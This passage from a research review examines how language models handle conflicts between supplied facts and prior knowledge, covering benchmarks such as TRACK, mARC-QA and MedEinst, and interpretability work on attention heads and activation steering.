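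An ideal reader of a 90% reliable document would switch much more sharply, following the document when its confidence in its own answer was below 90% and seldom when it was higher. This comparison is rough, because token probabilities are an imperfect measure of how often a model is right, and averaging over many questions smooths out a sharp change. Still, the slopes are shallow enough to suggest that the models gave their own confidence too little weight.

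A further test added four related documents to each prompt. GPT-4o and Claude Opus then followed the wrong document less often, but their overall accuracy fell and more of their answers matched neither source.

These rates come from 2024 models and don't show how often an assistant will mislead its users, because the test contains many more wrong documents than a normal search would return. Augenstein reports that conflicts were rare in documents her group retrieved to check claims, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a document.

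### Correct updates and longer reasoning

When a document corrects an outdated memory, the model may also have to reason from the correction. Asked where the current British prime minister's spouse was born, a model that remembers Rishi Sunak as prime minister has to replace him with Keir Starmer, then identify Starmer's wife and her birthplace. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACK, a benchmark of 1,500 such problems. A third are questions about facts from Wikidata, a third are programming tasks that depend on current versions of software libraries, and a third are mathematics problems.

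They broke each problem into the facts it needs, about four or five on average, and asked the model about each fact ten times. If the correct answer was not the most common one, they counted the fact as missing. They gave the model the problem either alone or with the missing facts added to the prompt. A strict score required a correct final answer and reasoning that contained every necessary fact. The table shows this score without and with the added facts for models that did not use extended reasoning. Most margins of error are between 2 and 4 points.

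| Model | Wikidata, without / with facts (%) | Programming, without / with facts (%) | Mathematics, without / with facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 / 13.1 | 18.7 / 18.1 | 34.8 / 33.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5 / 83.6 | 17.4 / 18.3 | 48.3 / 49.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.7 / 80.5 | 24.7 / 28.2 | 63.0 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3 / 77.7 | 27.2 / 27.8 | 68.8 / 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 / 70.8 | 35.9 / 36.8 | 79.3 / 86.4 |

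When given updated facts, the Qwen models and GPT-4.1-mini did much better on Wikidata questions. Elsewhere in the table, adding the facts mostly changed little, and it caused no clear loss anywhere. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's main claim that a model can do worse with updated facts than without them.

The clear losses came with other ways of using the facts. MeLLo, for example, stores the facts outside the prompt and has the model split the question into parts and look up what it needs. It lowered Qwen3 8B's strict score in mathematics from 68.8% to 49.5%, and its share of correct answers from 85.0% to 65.3%. This loss may come from splitting up the problem rather than from a conflict with memory.

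Extended reasoning also lowered the strict score, sometimes while the answers improved. When Qwen3 4B was given the facts and used extended reasoning, its share of correct answers in mathematics rose from 74.1% to 87.5%, but its strict score fell from 63.0% to 36.5% because its reasoning less often contained every required fact. The same pattern would appear if the model solved the problems correctly in another way. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the facts from that of extended reasoning, because the models without the facts did not use extended reasoning. The programming results are better evidence of harm, because Qwen3 8B's share of correct programs also fell, from 39.7% to 32.1%.

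The abstract also reports that performance gets worse as models receive more updated facts, but the extra facts in that experiment belonged to other questions. When Qwen3 1.7B received the missing facts for all 500 Wikidata questions together, its score dropped from 83.6% to 22.2%, still well above the 4.5% it reached with no facts. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. The smaller model's drop shows that it had trouble finding the relevant facts among hundreds of others, which is a different problem from rejecting them.

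It is also unclear how many of TRACK's cases are knowledge conflicts. A model with no information about a recent event has no memory that contradicts the given fact, and some of the mathematical "facts" are steps in a calculation, such as finding the third side of a right-angled triangle. Failures on programming tasks often have another cause. With extended reasoning, o4-mini used all the required facts in 77.0% of its attempts but met the strict standard in only 40.6%, so its programs often failed even when it used the facts about how the library worked.

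The strict score catches a mistake that ordinary grading misses. When asked where an office-holder's spouse was born, a model may reason from a former office-holder and still answer correctly because both spouses were born in the same place. On the Wikidata questions, Llama 3.2 11B gave the right answer 34.0% of the time with the facts in its prompt, but only 13.1% of its responses both gave the right answer and contained all the facts needed to reach it.

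## Unusual cases in medicine

Medical knowledge can mislead a model even when neither that knowledge nor the patient's record is wrong. For example, reduced alertness in someone who takes blood thinners often suggests bleeding in the brain, but one detail in the record can make the usual response useless or harmful. Textbooks and exams consist mostly of typical cases, so a high exam score is little evidence that a model handles such exceptions well. If 2% of patients have a detail of this kind, a model that gets all of their cases wrong and 95% of the others right is still 93% accurate overall.

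The Einstellung effect is psychologists' term for the tendency to reuse a familiar solution where it no longer fits. Abraham Luchins described it in 1942 with problems about water jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, you can measure out 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. People who had solved several problems this way often used the same method to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3, although they could have filled the 23-unit jar and poured off 3.

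### Familiar cues as traps

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions to provoke this effect, in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. The set, called mARC-QA, is described in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* and uses three kinds of trap. Some questions contain a familiar cue along with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. Others make a routine test or treatment tempting when the sensible choice is to find out more first. In the third kind, a measurement lies near the usual cutoff for treatment, but the question gives a reason that cutoff doesn't apply.

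One question describes a patient with reduced alertness who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. The patient also has anencephaly, which the question treats as the complete absence of a brain. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Anticoagulants make bleeding more likely, so reduced alertness would normally suggest a brain bleed and call for a CT scan of the head.
2. A brain bleed requires a brain.
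3. This patient has no brain, so there can be no brain bleed.
4. The reduced alertness must have another cause, and the right choice is to get more clinical information.

A model that stops after the first step orders the scan. GPT-4o argued that the patient's abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, made a bleed possible, but any patient without a brain would have an abnormal EEG. In another question, about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 wanted to repeat the measurement on the forehead and falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for this. It invented a fact to keep the routine step, much as it invented a duck named "Chicken" in the altered riddle.

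Five physicians averaged 66%. The four best models in the study did significantly worse, even with a chain of thought: DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%. Several models scored around or below 20%, the level expected from guessing. Three models with special medical training scored close to 0%, but mainly because their answers went off topic.

Kim and colleagues also report that the models were overconfident. They asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and took the agreement between the answers as the model's confidence. They then calculated the Brier score, which for N questions is

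(1/N) Σ(confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the worst possible score, 1. But wherever they could, the researchers had the models always choose the most probable next token. A model that gave its favourite answer a probability of only 40% could then repeat it 15 times and look certain. The finding may therefore partly reflect this setting.

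The errors look like cases of prior knowledge overriding the given facts, but the test doesn't isolate that cause. It doesn't pair its questions with ordinary versions, such as a version of the anticoagulant question in which the patient has a brain and the scan is right. Just over half of the questions (53%) offer the option of seeking more information, and a model that always chose it could score many points without noticing the unusual detail. To limit errors from missing knowledge, Kim and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three physicians considered fair for a medical graduate. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the questions trigger the Einstellung effect.

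Some of the cases are also barely possible. Babies with anencephaly rarely live beyond a few days, but none of the questions concerns an infant. A doctor who saw anencephaly in an older patient's record might well suspect a mistake, and a CT scan would show whether the patient has a brain. The researchers concede that such questions are unlikely to arise in practice, and say they wanted to find weaknesses in the models' reasoning rather than predict clinical performance.

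On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians also answered incorrectly, and DeepSeek-R1 was consistently wrong on eight of those. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have produced inconsistent answers. That is true of ambiguous questions, but if the answer key were wrong, good physicians and a good model would both "fail" consistently. The researchers also inspected the eight questions and found no systematic flaws, which is better evidence that the questions were sound.

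### The same questions a year later

Most of the same team repeated the test with newer models. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, report that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, while the physicians averaged 66%. The scores of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' average. The test could easily miss a real difference, though, because it included only five physicians, and their average has a confidence interval from 55% to 75%. GPT-5.1 also rejected the idea of measuring blood pressure on the forehead.

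This large improvement considerably weakens the original conclusion. Some of the improvement could come from newer models having trained on the questions, which are publicly available. The results cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

Shidara and colleagues suggest that the best models may be less prone to the Einstellung effect than people. They selected 20 questions that most physicians had missed, and the top five models were confidently right on 55% to 70% of them. But selecting questions this way guaranteed that the physicians would do badly. If the researchers had selected questions that Claude Opus 4.1 missed, the physicians would have had the advantage.

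Language models still seem to be weak at asking for missing information. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that newer models gather information better (a correlation of 0.51 between release date and performance), but that the best score was only 68%. The paper interprets this as a barrier that larger models alone are unlikely to overcome. But the best score so far is weak evidence of a barrier, especially when scores are still rising.

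### Two patients who differ in one finding

Matched pairs are a better test of whether prior knowledge overrides the given facts. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, a fast heartbeat, low blood oxygen and a family history of collapsed lung. In the first version, he has had a collapsed lung himself, and the expected diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the altered version, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, typically in the leg), and the expected diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, in which a clot blocks an artery in the lung.

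The paper's main measure is the share of pairs in which a model repeated the first patient's diagnosis for the second, counting only pairs where it diagnosed the first patient correctly. The table shows this rate and the other possible outcomes, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | First patient correct (%) | Of those, second also correct (%) | Repeats first diagnosis (%) | Gives another wrong diagnosis (%) |
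|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 29 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 20 | 61 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 29 | 43 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 45 | 16 | 66 | 18 |

All five models repeated the old diagnosis more often than they switched to the new one. This is the clearest sign of override in the medical tests, since the models had just diagnosed the first patient correctly. In just over a third of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the changed finding. In the rest, it either gave the finding too little thought or explained it away.

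The size of the effect is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the source data gave the correct diagnosis and its closest rival probabilities within half a percentage point of each other. A model that could not tell the two diseases apart and picked one at random each time would repeat its first diagnosis in half the pairs. When the models named either of the two diseases for the second patient, GPT-5 chose the old one 64% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% of the time. Both rates are above 50% but well below the 100% expected of a model that never responds to the changed finding.

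The scoring can also treat the right answer as more certain than it is. An earlier clot makes an embolism more likely, but a collapsed lung is still possible in a young smoker with a family history of it, and a doctor would order a scan before deciding. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1% of them, so most of the altered cases are at least medically reasonable. The answer to the anencephaly question is more certain, because the unusual fact makes the usual diagnosis impossible.

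### Parents who had already agreed

In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Soffer, Sorin and colleagues tested language models on altered versions of well-known puzzles and ethical dilemmas, including the surgeon riddle. According to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where two of them work, in one dilemma parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. The researchers changed it to say that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

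The test format probably doesn't explain these answers, because they refer to a refusal that the altered text rules out. The models must have taken the refusal from the familiar version. The altered text is also unlikely to be read as a misquotation, since nobody writes that the parents have consented when they mean that they refuse. The child would get the transfusion either way, but a hospital that followed the advice might start legal proceedings against parents who had agreed to the treatment.

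The example can't show how often such errors occur, because "many models" is not a rate. These dilemmas are also famous teaching cases, and they resemble the altered puzzles more than they resemble an ordinary patient's record.

### When the correct option is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the answer options in medical exam questions but kept the patient descriptions the same. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard collection of such questions, and replaced the correct option in each, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and six models answered both versions of those 68.

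| Model | Original (%) | Correct option replaced (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.7 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.7 | 38.2 |

The paper's text assigns three of these drops to different models than its table does, but only the table's figures add up. The published confidence intervals also look unreliable. Their limits all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 74, not 68, so they seem to come from a different version of the test set.

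The two versions set slightly different tasks, though Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both because the clinical reasoning is the same. A model can answer the original by finding the best option, but in the modified version it has to decide that every remaining option is bad enough to reject. That is hard to decide when a question asks for the "most appropriate" step, as exam questions often do, because the second-best option may still be decent. The exclusion of 32 questions from the test suggests that this difficulty is real.

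A strong alternative explanation for this result is that models are reluctant to choose "none of the other answers". That option is correct whenever it appears, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. No doctors took the modified test, so we don't know how much their scores would fall. Most importantly, no fact about the patient conflicts with prior knowledge. A model that faithfully followed its medical knowledge would notice that the right treatment was missing, so a failure here is not an override in the sense used so far.

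The two reasoning models lost the least accuracy. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted that the study left out stronger ones, such as GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How much one finding should change a judgement

Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to assess how trainees handle uncertainty. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds one new finding. Trainees rate how much the finding makes that option more or less suitable, usually on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

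These questions have no single correct answer. As Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain, the score reflects agreement with a panel of experts. In the usual method, the credit for an answer is

(number of experts who chose it) / (number who chose the most popular answer)

Suppose six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. Answering +1 earns full credit, +2 earns half and 0 earns a sixth.

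McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten collections, nine of them previously unreleased, and later published the study in *NEJM AI* (2025). Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, gives scores of 63.6% for GPT-4o, 58.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 58.5% for o1-preview and 54.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared these scores with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The models often matched or beat the students but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Unusually, the reasoning model, o1-preview, did worse than GPT-4o.

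A script concordance test measures sensitivity to a new fact more directly than an ordinary exam, but it doesn't isolate override. The question highlights the new finding, so a model can hardly overlook it, and there is no stock answer to fall back on. A model can also score low by reacting too strongly to the finding. In the invented example, a model that answered +2 would lose half the credit even though it understood which way the finding pointed. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the models' low scores to overconfidence, which would fit overreaction better than attachment to the first diagnosis.

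### Examination questions and real patients

These tests of inflexible reasoning all use exam-style questions, teaching cases or invented patients, so they do not measure how often a model overrides an unusual fact in a real patient's record. Real records are longer and messier than exam questions, so the deciding fact may be harder to find. But real records are not written to mislead, and a doctor can ask a follow-up question or order a test.

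Studies that do use real cases tend to test something else. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which o1 consistently outperformed physicians on diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases. The same model scored 48% on mARC-QA, so a model can do well on real cases overall and badly on questions designed to mislead it. An overall score on real cases can't show whether models rarely override the given facts or whether few cases provoke them to do so. To find out, researchers could take real records, change one deciding fact in each, and have doctors and models judge both versions.

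## What happens inside the model, and steering it

The tests so far examine prompts and answers but don't show what happens between them. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can record the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They can also change some of those numbers and see whether the answer changes.

### Hidden states, directions and interventions

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector, called a hidden state. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers (24 in the small research model Pythia 1.4B, 64 in Qwen2.5 32B), and each layer adds to it. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

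Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, for example from "Poland" to the end of a question about its capital. Each layer also has a feed-forward network of simple units called neurons, which processes each token's state separately.

Researchers often look for a direction in a model's hidden states that represents a property, such as whether a statement is true. They average the hidden states for prompts that have the property and subtract the average for prompts that lack it. If each hidden state had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), so only the first number would represent the property. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

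Finding such a direction shows only a correlation, because a hidden state can contain information that the model never uses in its answer. The classifiers that Haller and colleagues trained to separate true from false statements have this limitation. To show that a direction matters, researchers have to intervene, for example by adding it to the hidden state and checking whether the answer changes. Even then, a large enough change to the hidden state may alter the answer in a way that doesn't reflect how the model normally works.

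### Validity and plausibility

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) used directions to study why models show content effects. They tested ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether syllogisms about related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, were valid. In a separate task, they judged whether single statements were true.

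The researchers recorded the hidden state just before each answer. At each layer, the validity direction is the average state before the answer "valid" minus the average before "invalid". The plausibility direction is the same difference for "true" and "false". They grouped the states by the models' answers rather than the correct ones because they were studying the models' judgments of validity and truth.

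In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64. For comparison, the validity direction had cosines of only −0.17 to 0.13 with directions for harmless against harmful requests and for broader against narrower terms, so the alignment isn't just a result of both tasks having two possible answers. However, "valid" and "true" both express approval of what the prompt asserts, which "harmless" and "broader" do not, so a general direction for approval could explain part of the alignment. A comparison with another kind of approval, such as judging whether a sum is correct, would help to test this.

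Adding or subtracting either direction at a late layer could reverse nearly all the answers on its own task. The plausibility direction could also reverse judgements of validity, and the validity direction could reverse judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than 75% of answers in at least one layer. But if two directions have a cosine of 0.6, adding one also moves the state along the other by 60% of the added length. The effect across tasks therefore follows partly from the alignment between the directions, and adds only limited evidence beyond it.

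Closer alignment was associated with a larger content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect as how much more accurate a model is, on average, when plausibility and validity agree than when they conflict, so a model that always answers "invalid" scores zero. Each 0.1 increase in the cosine predicted a content effect 5.6 percentage points larger (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 10.1). The data come from only ten models with different prompts, so the relationship is less certain than 57 data points would suggest.

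Alignment can't fully explain the content effect, because chain of thought greatly reduced the effect without significantly changing the alignment. Bertolazzi and colleagues say they have not explained this, and suggest studying how the directions develop as the model writes its reasoning. They also conjecture that the alignment comes from training text in which valid arguments usually have true premises.

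They then tried to reduce the content effect by changing the model's internal state. They subtracted the average state during the truth task from the average state during the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the resulting vector to the model's state.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, direct answer | 81.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with added vector | 82.2 | 7.2 |
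| Qwen2.5 32B, chain of thought | 94.6 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, direct answer | 86.5 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, with added vector | 96.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, chain of thought | 96.7 | 1.4 |

For Qwen2.5 32B, the vector nearly removed the content effect but hardly improved accuracy, so the model must have made new mistakes in place of many of the old ones. The accuracy for Qwen3 14B with the vector matches the chain-of-thought figure to the second decimal place, so it may be a copying error. The researchers chose the layer for each model by comparing results across layers, which favours the method.

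### A reasoning circuit and the beliefs that affect it

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a circuit that solves a syllogism in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters. A circuit is a set of components that can do a task without the rest of the model and that the model needs to do the task well. They gave the model the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured how much more strongly it predicted C than B as the next token.

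Their main method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt and record the output of every component.
2. Replace the second B with a new letter, so that the premises no longer connect, and run the model again.
3. Repeat the altered run, but give one component the output it had in the original run.
4. Measure how far the preference for C returns. The more it returns, the more that component matters.

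The early layers favour repeating the first premise, "all A are B". Several attention heads then detect that B has occurred twice, and a head in layer 11 makes the model less likely to predict B. Later heads carry information about the terms to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts C.

This task is a narrow test of logic. "All A are B" also follows from the premises, because it is one of them, so the test shows only whether the model favors the new conclusion. A mechanism that avoids repeated words could produce that preference without using the logical relation between the premises and the conclusion. Kim, Valentino and Freitas conclude that the mechanism transfers to other types of syllogism but is not a general logical rule.

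When the researchers replaced the letters with words, some premises were true ("all men are humans") and others were false ("all people are blond"). The model still needed the circuit, but additional attention heads that carry everyday knowledge also contributed to the answer. The researchers call this contamination. On this account, beliefs add to the result of the formal process rather than replace it, which would explain why a model can be sensitive to both logic and content.

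They found similar suppression of the repeated term in larger models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. They also found that the contributions of attention heads became more complex as models grew, and they interpret this as a sign of increasing contamination by beliefs. But larger models can divide any task among more heads, so the added complexity need not come from beliefs.

### Heads that favour memory or the prompt

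Attention heads also affect how a model resolves knowledge conflicts. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts that call London the capital of Poland, a test that Fouilhé and colleagues later repeated. A model's final hidden state is the sum of what its components add, so they could calculate how much each of Pythia 1.4B's 384 heads favoured "Warsaw" over "London". They identified one "memory head" that favoured remembered capitals and one "in-context head" that favoured the city in the prompt.

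Multiplying the memory head's contribution by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of remembered answers from 43% to 4%. A negative factor reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it. The result shows how strongly one head can push the answer, but not how much of the usual preference for "Warsaw" comes from that head.

Making the model favour remembered answers was harder. Amplifying the memory head raised their share only to 50%. The head also seems to specialise in geography. When Yu and colleagues applied the same adjustment to other facts, such as which company makes a product, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more that were neither.

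A head's role can also depend on how the prompt presents the false claim. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off individual heads in Gemma 2B, first when the prompt contained one false sentence about a capital and then when it contained a fluent false passage. The table covers the four heads with the largest effect in the first case and shows how switching off each one changed the probability of the false answer.

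| Head (layer, number) | With one false sentence | With a fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the prompt contained one false sentence, all four heads suppressed the prompt's answer, since removing them made that answer more likely. When the prompt contained a fluent passage, two of the heads supported its answer. The labels "memory head" and "context head" therefore describe what a head does with a certain kind of prompt, not a fixed function.

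Li, Chen and Tong show how this could happen in a simplified model where the same head can recall a fact and copy a word from the prompt. It gives the remembered answer if

e^(C₂) × C₄ > e^(C₁) × C₃

C₁ and C₂ are how strongly the head attends to the cue for copying and to the subject of the fact. C₃ and C₄ are how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the remembered one. If C₃ and C₄ are equal, C₁ is 2 and C₂ is 1, copying outweighs memory by about 7.4 to 2.7. If a different prompt raises C₂ to 3, memory outweighs copying by about 20.1 to 7.4, although the head is the same.

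Changes to several heads can also cancel out. Given a fluent false passage, Gemma 2B assigned a probability of 0.03 to the target answer, the remembered capital. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A change in an early layer alters what later heads receive, so they may no longer behave as they did when the researchers tested them separately.

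Their method, JuICE, avoids part of this problem by running the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few heads that had a consistent effect across several kinds of conflict, and the second adds scaled copies of these outputs back in. When prompts contained fluent false passages, JuICE raised Gemma 2B's accuracy on six kinds of fact from 0.2% to 73.4%, while an instruction to rely on memory raised it only to 10.5%. JuICE can also make a model rely on the prompt over its memory. When Llama 3 8B had to give proverbs an unusual ending, JuICE raised its accuracy from 24.5% to 75.4%, while an instruction to use the prompt did not help (23.9%).

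The comparison with instructions is not entirely fair, because these were base models that had not received the usual training to follow instructions. JuICE also needs someone to choose in advance whether the model should rely on its memory or on the prompt, so it doesn't help decide which is right.

In 31 models, Fouilhé and colleagues converted the hidden state after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. A clear preference for either the remembered answer or the prompt's answer emerged only in the second half of the network.

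Neurons in the feed-forward networks also affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from prior knowledge. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studies entropy neurons, which affect how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Switching them off in Phi-1.5 changed the source of the model's answers more than switching off almost any of 100 equally large random sets of other neurons. Most of the changes were towards the prompt's answer, which suggests that entropy neurons normally restrain copying. But the effect was small, with a reported rate of change of 2.5% in Phi-1.5 and between 2% and 6.2% in three other models.

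### Activation steering step by step

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. The parameters stay the same, so a developer can switch the change on or off for each prompt. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, applied it to syllogisms:

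1. Collect pairs of hidden states, with one state a⁺ from an argument the model judged correctly and one state a⁻ from an argument where its content misled the model.
2. Average the differences over the N pairs to get the steering vector, v = (1/N) Σ(a⁺ − a⁻).
3. Choose where to add it. Classifiers could read validity and plausibility best in the third quarter of the layers, so the researchers used those.
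4. For each new argument, replace the last token's hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the vector.

The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples, using the best value of α for each model.

| Model | Accuracy, before / after (%) | Content effect, before / after (points) | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 / 73.6 | 44.0 / 6.4 | −0.9 |
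| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8 / 77.8 | 17.5 / 17.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 / 85.1 | 30.8 / 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.3 / 74.1 | 32.4 / 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 / 83.3 | 8.5 / 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75.7 / 77.8 | 14.4 / 12.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.3 / 85.3 | 7.1 / 7.1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9 / 89.9 | 5.4 / 1.0 | −1.5 |

Steering did not help two of the eight models at any strength. For two others, including the one that improved most, subtracting the vector worked better than adding it. If the vector points from biased answers towards correct ones, adding it should work better. Valentino and colleagues found that the sign of α controls accuracy on valid and invalid arguments, so the vector may partly control how readily a model answers "valid".

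They chose α to maximise accuracy divided by the content effect, which can favour a less accurate model. When the prompt included worked examples, steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7%, but the ratio still rose slightly because the content effect fell from 20.3 to 14.8 points.

To help the models that did not respond, the researchers made the steering depend on the argument. Their method, K-CAST, compares the hidden state for a new argument with stored states for arguments whose validity is known. The k most similar ones vote on whether the new argument is valid. If y is +1 for a majority of valid arguments and −1 for a majority of invalid ones, the new state is

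h − y × α × v

This raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. But the vote is already a judgement of whether the argument is valid, based on correct labels, and the steering pushes the model's answer toward that judgement. The gain shows that the hidden states contain usable information about validity. It is weaker evidence that steering made the model reason better, because much of the improvement could come from the vote.

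The paper reports few side effects on the models' ability to predict text in several languages, and partial transfer to other reasoning tasks.

### Steering towards an abstract version

A newer method replaces the fixed vector with a prediction for each argument. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) pairs ordinary syllogisms with versions that replace the terms with letters, such as "All X need Y" for "All flowers need water". It then trains small networks, called Abstractors, to take the hidden state for an ordinary syllogism and predict a state like those for the abstract versions.

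The model reads each new argument twice. An Abstractor uses the first reading to predict the abstract state â, and during the second reading the method mixes this into the model's own state h in five or six middle layers:

h′ = (1 − α) × h + α × â

The strength α rises from zero at the start of the argument to its maximum at the end. The table shows scores before and after steering. The score is accuracy × (1 − belief bias), where belief bias is again the gap in accuracy between arguments whose plausibility matches their validity and all other arguments. The researchers trained the Abstractors only on English.

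| Model | English | Six widely used languages | Bengali, Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8 / 95.4 | 42.9 / 86.1 | 55.2 / 64.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.3 / 97.8 | 57.5 / 86.9 | 54.0 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 / 98.0 | 43.9 / 89.0 | 47.0 / 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.4 / 97.0 | 63.5 / 90.1 | 58.0 / 79.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 / 96.1 | 30.0 / 75.4 | 47.6 / 53.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 63.9 / 97.6 | 49.2 / 86.1 | 50.4 / 69.2 |

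Accuracy alone rose less than this score. The paper's figures imply that Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy in English rose from about 80% to 96%, while its belief bias fell from about 37 points to less than one.

The steered models also judged ordinary arguments more accurately than the unsteered models judged the abstract versions. Qwen2.5 7B was right on only 83% of the abstract arguments, which the paper treats as an upper limit for steering. If the Abstractor only removed the content, the steered model should not exceed that limit. It probably did so because the training used correct labels. Training pulled each prediction towards an abstract argument of the same validity that the model had judged correctly, and pushed it away from one of the opposite validity. An Abstractor can therefore learn to recognise valid arguments as well as to remove content.

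Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. When the researchers trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments and used the correct label to choose between them, accuracy was close to 100% in English and the other widely used languages. The chosen Abstractor evidently determined the answer. Success in other languages shows that a single Abstractor learns more than English vocabulary. But the dataset has only 24 logical forms, and the researchers don't report testing on forms left out of training, so it may have learned only which of these forms are valid.

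Maraia and colleagues compared steering with other methods on three of the models. Fine-tuning, which does change parameters, scored about the same as steering on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B but lower on Mistral 7B (88.1, against 94.8 for steering). Chain of thought did much worse, scoring between 34.3 and 81.7, but the prompt asked the models to finish their reasoning within a few sentences. Bertolazzi and colleagues report much better chain-of-thought results, which suggests that the size of steering's advantage depends on the model and the prompt.

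Steering also makes the model worse at tasks other than logic. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by up to 5% at the best strengths and by more than 10% at high strengths. As the strength increased, accuracy fell sharply on factual exam questions and less on reasoning subjects such as abstract algebra. These losses are unsurprising because the method suppresses content, and a model needs its prior knowledge to answer a geography question. A developer would have to switch steering on only for the prompts that need it.

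### Evidence about leading models

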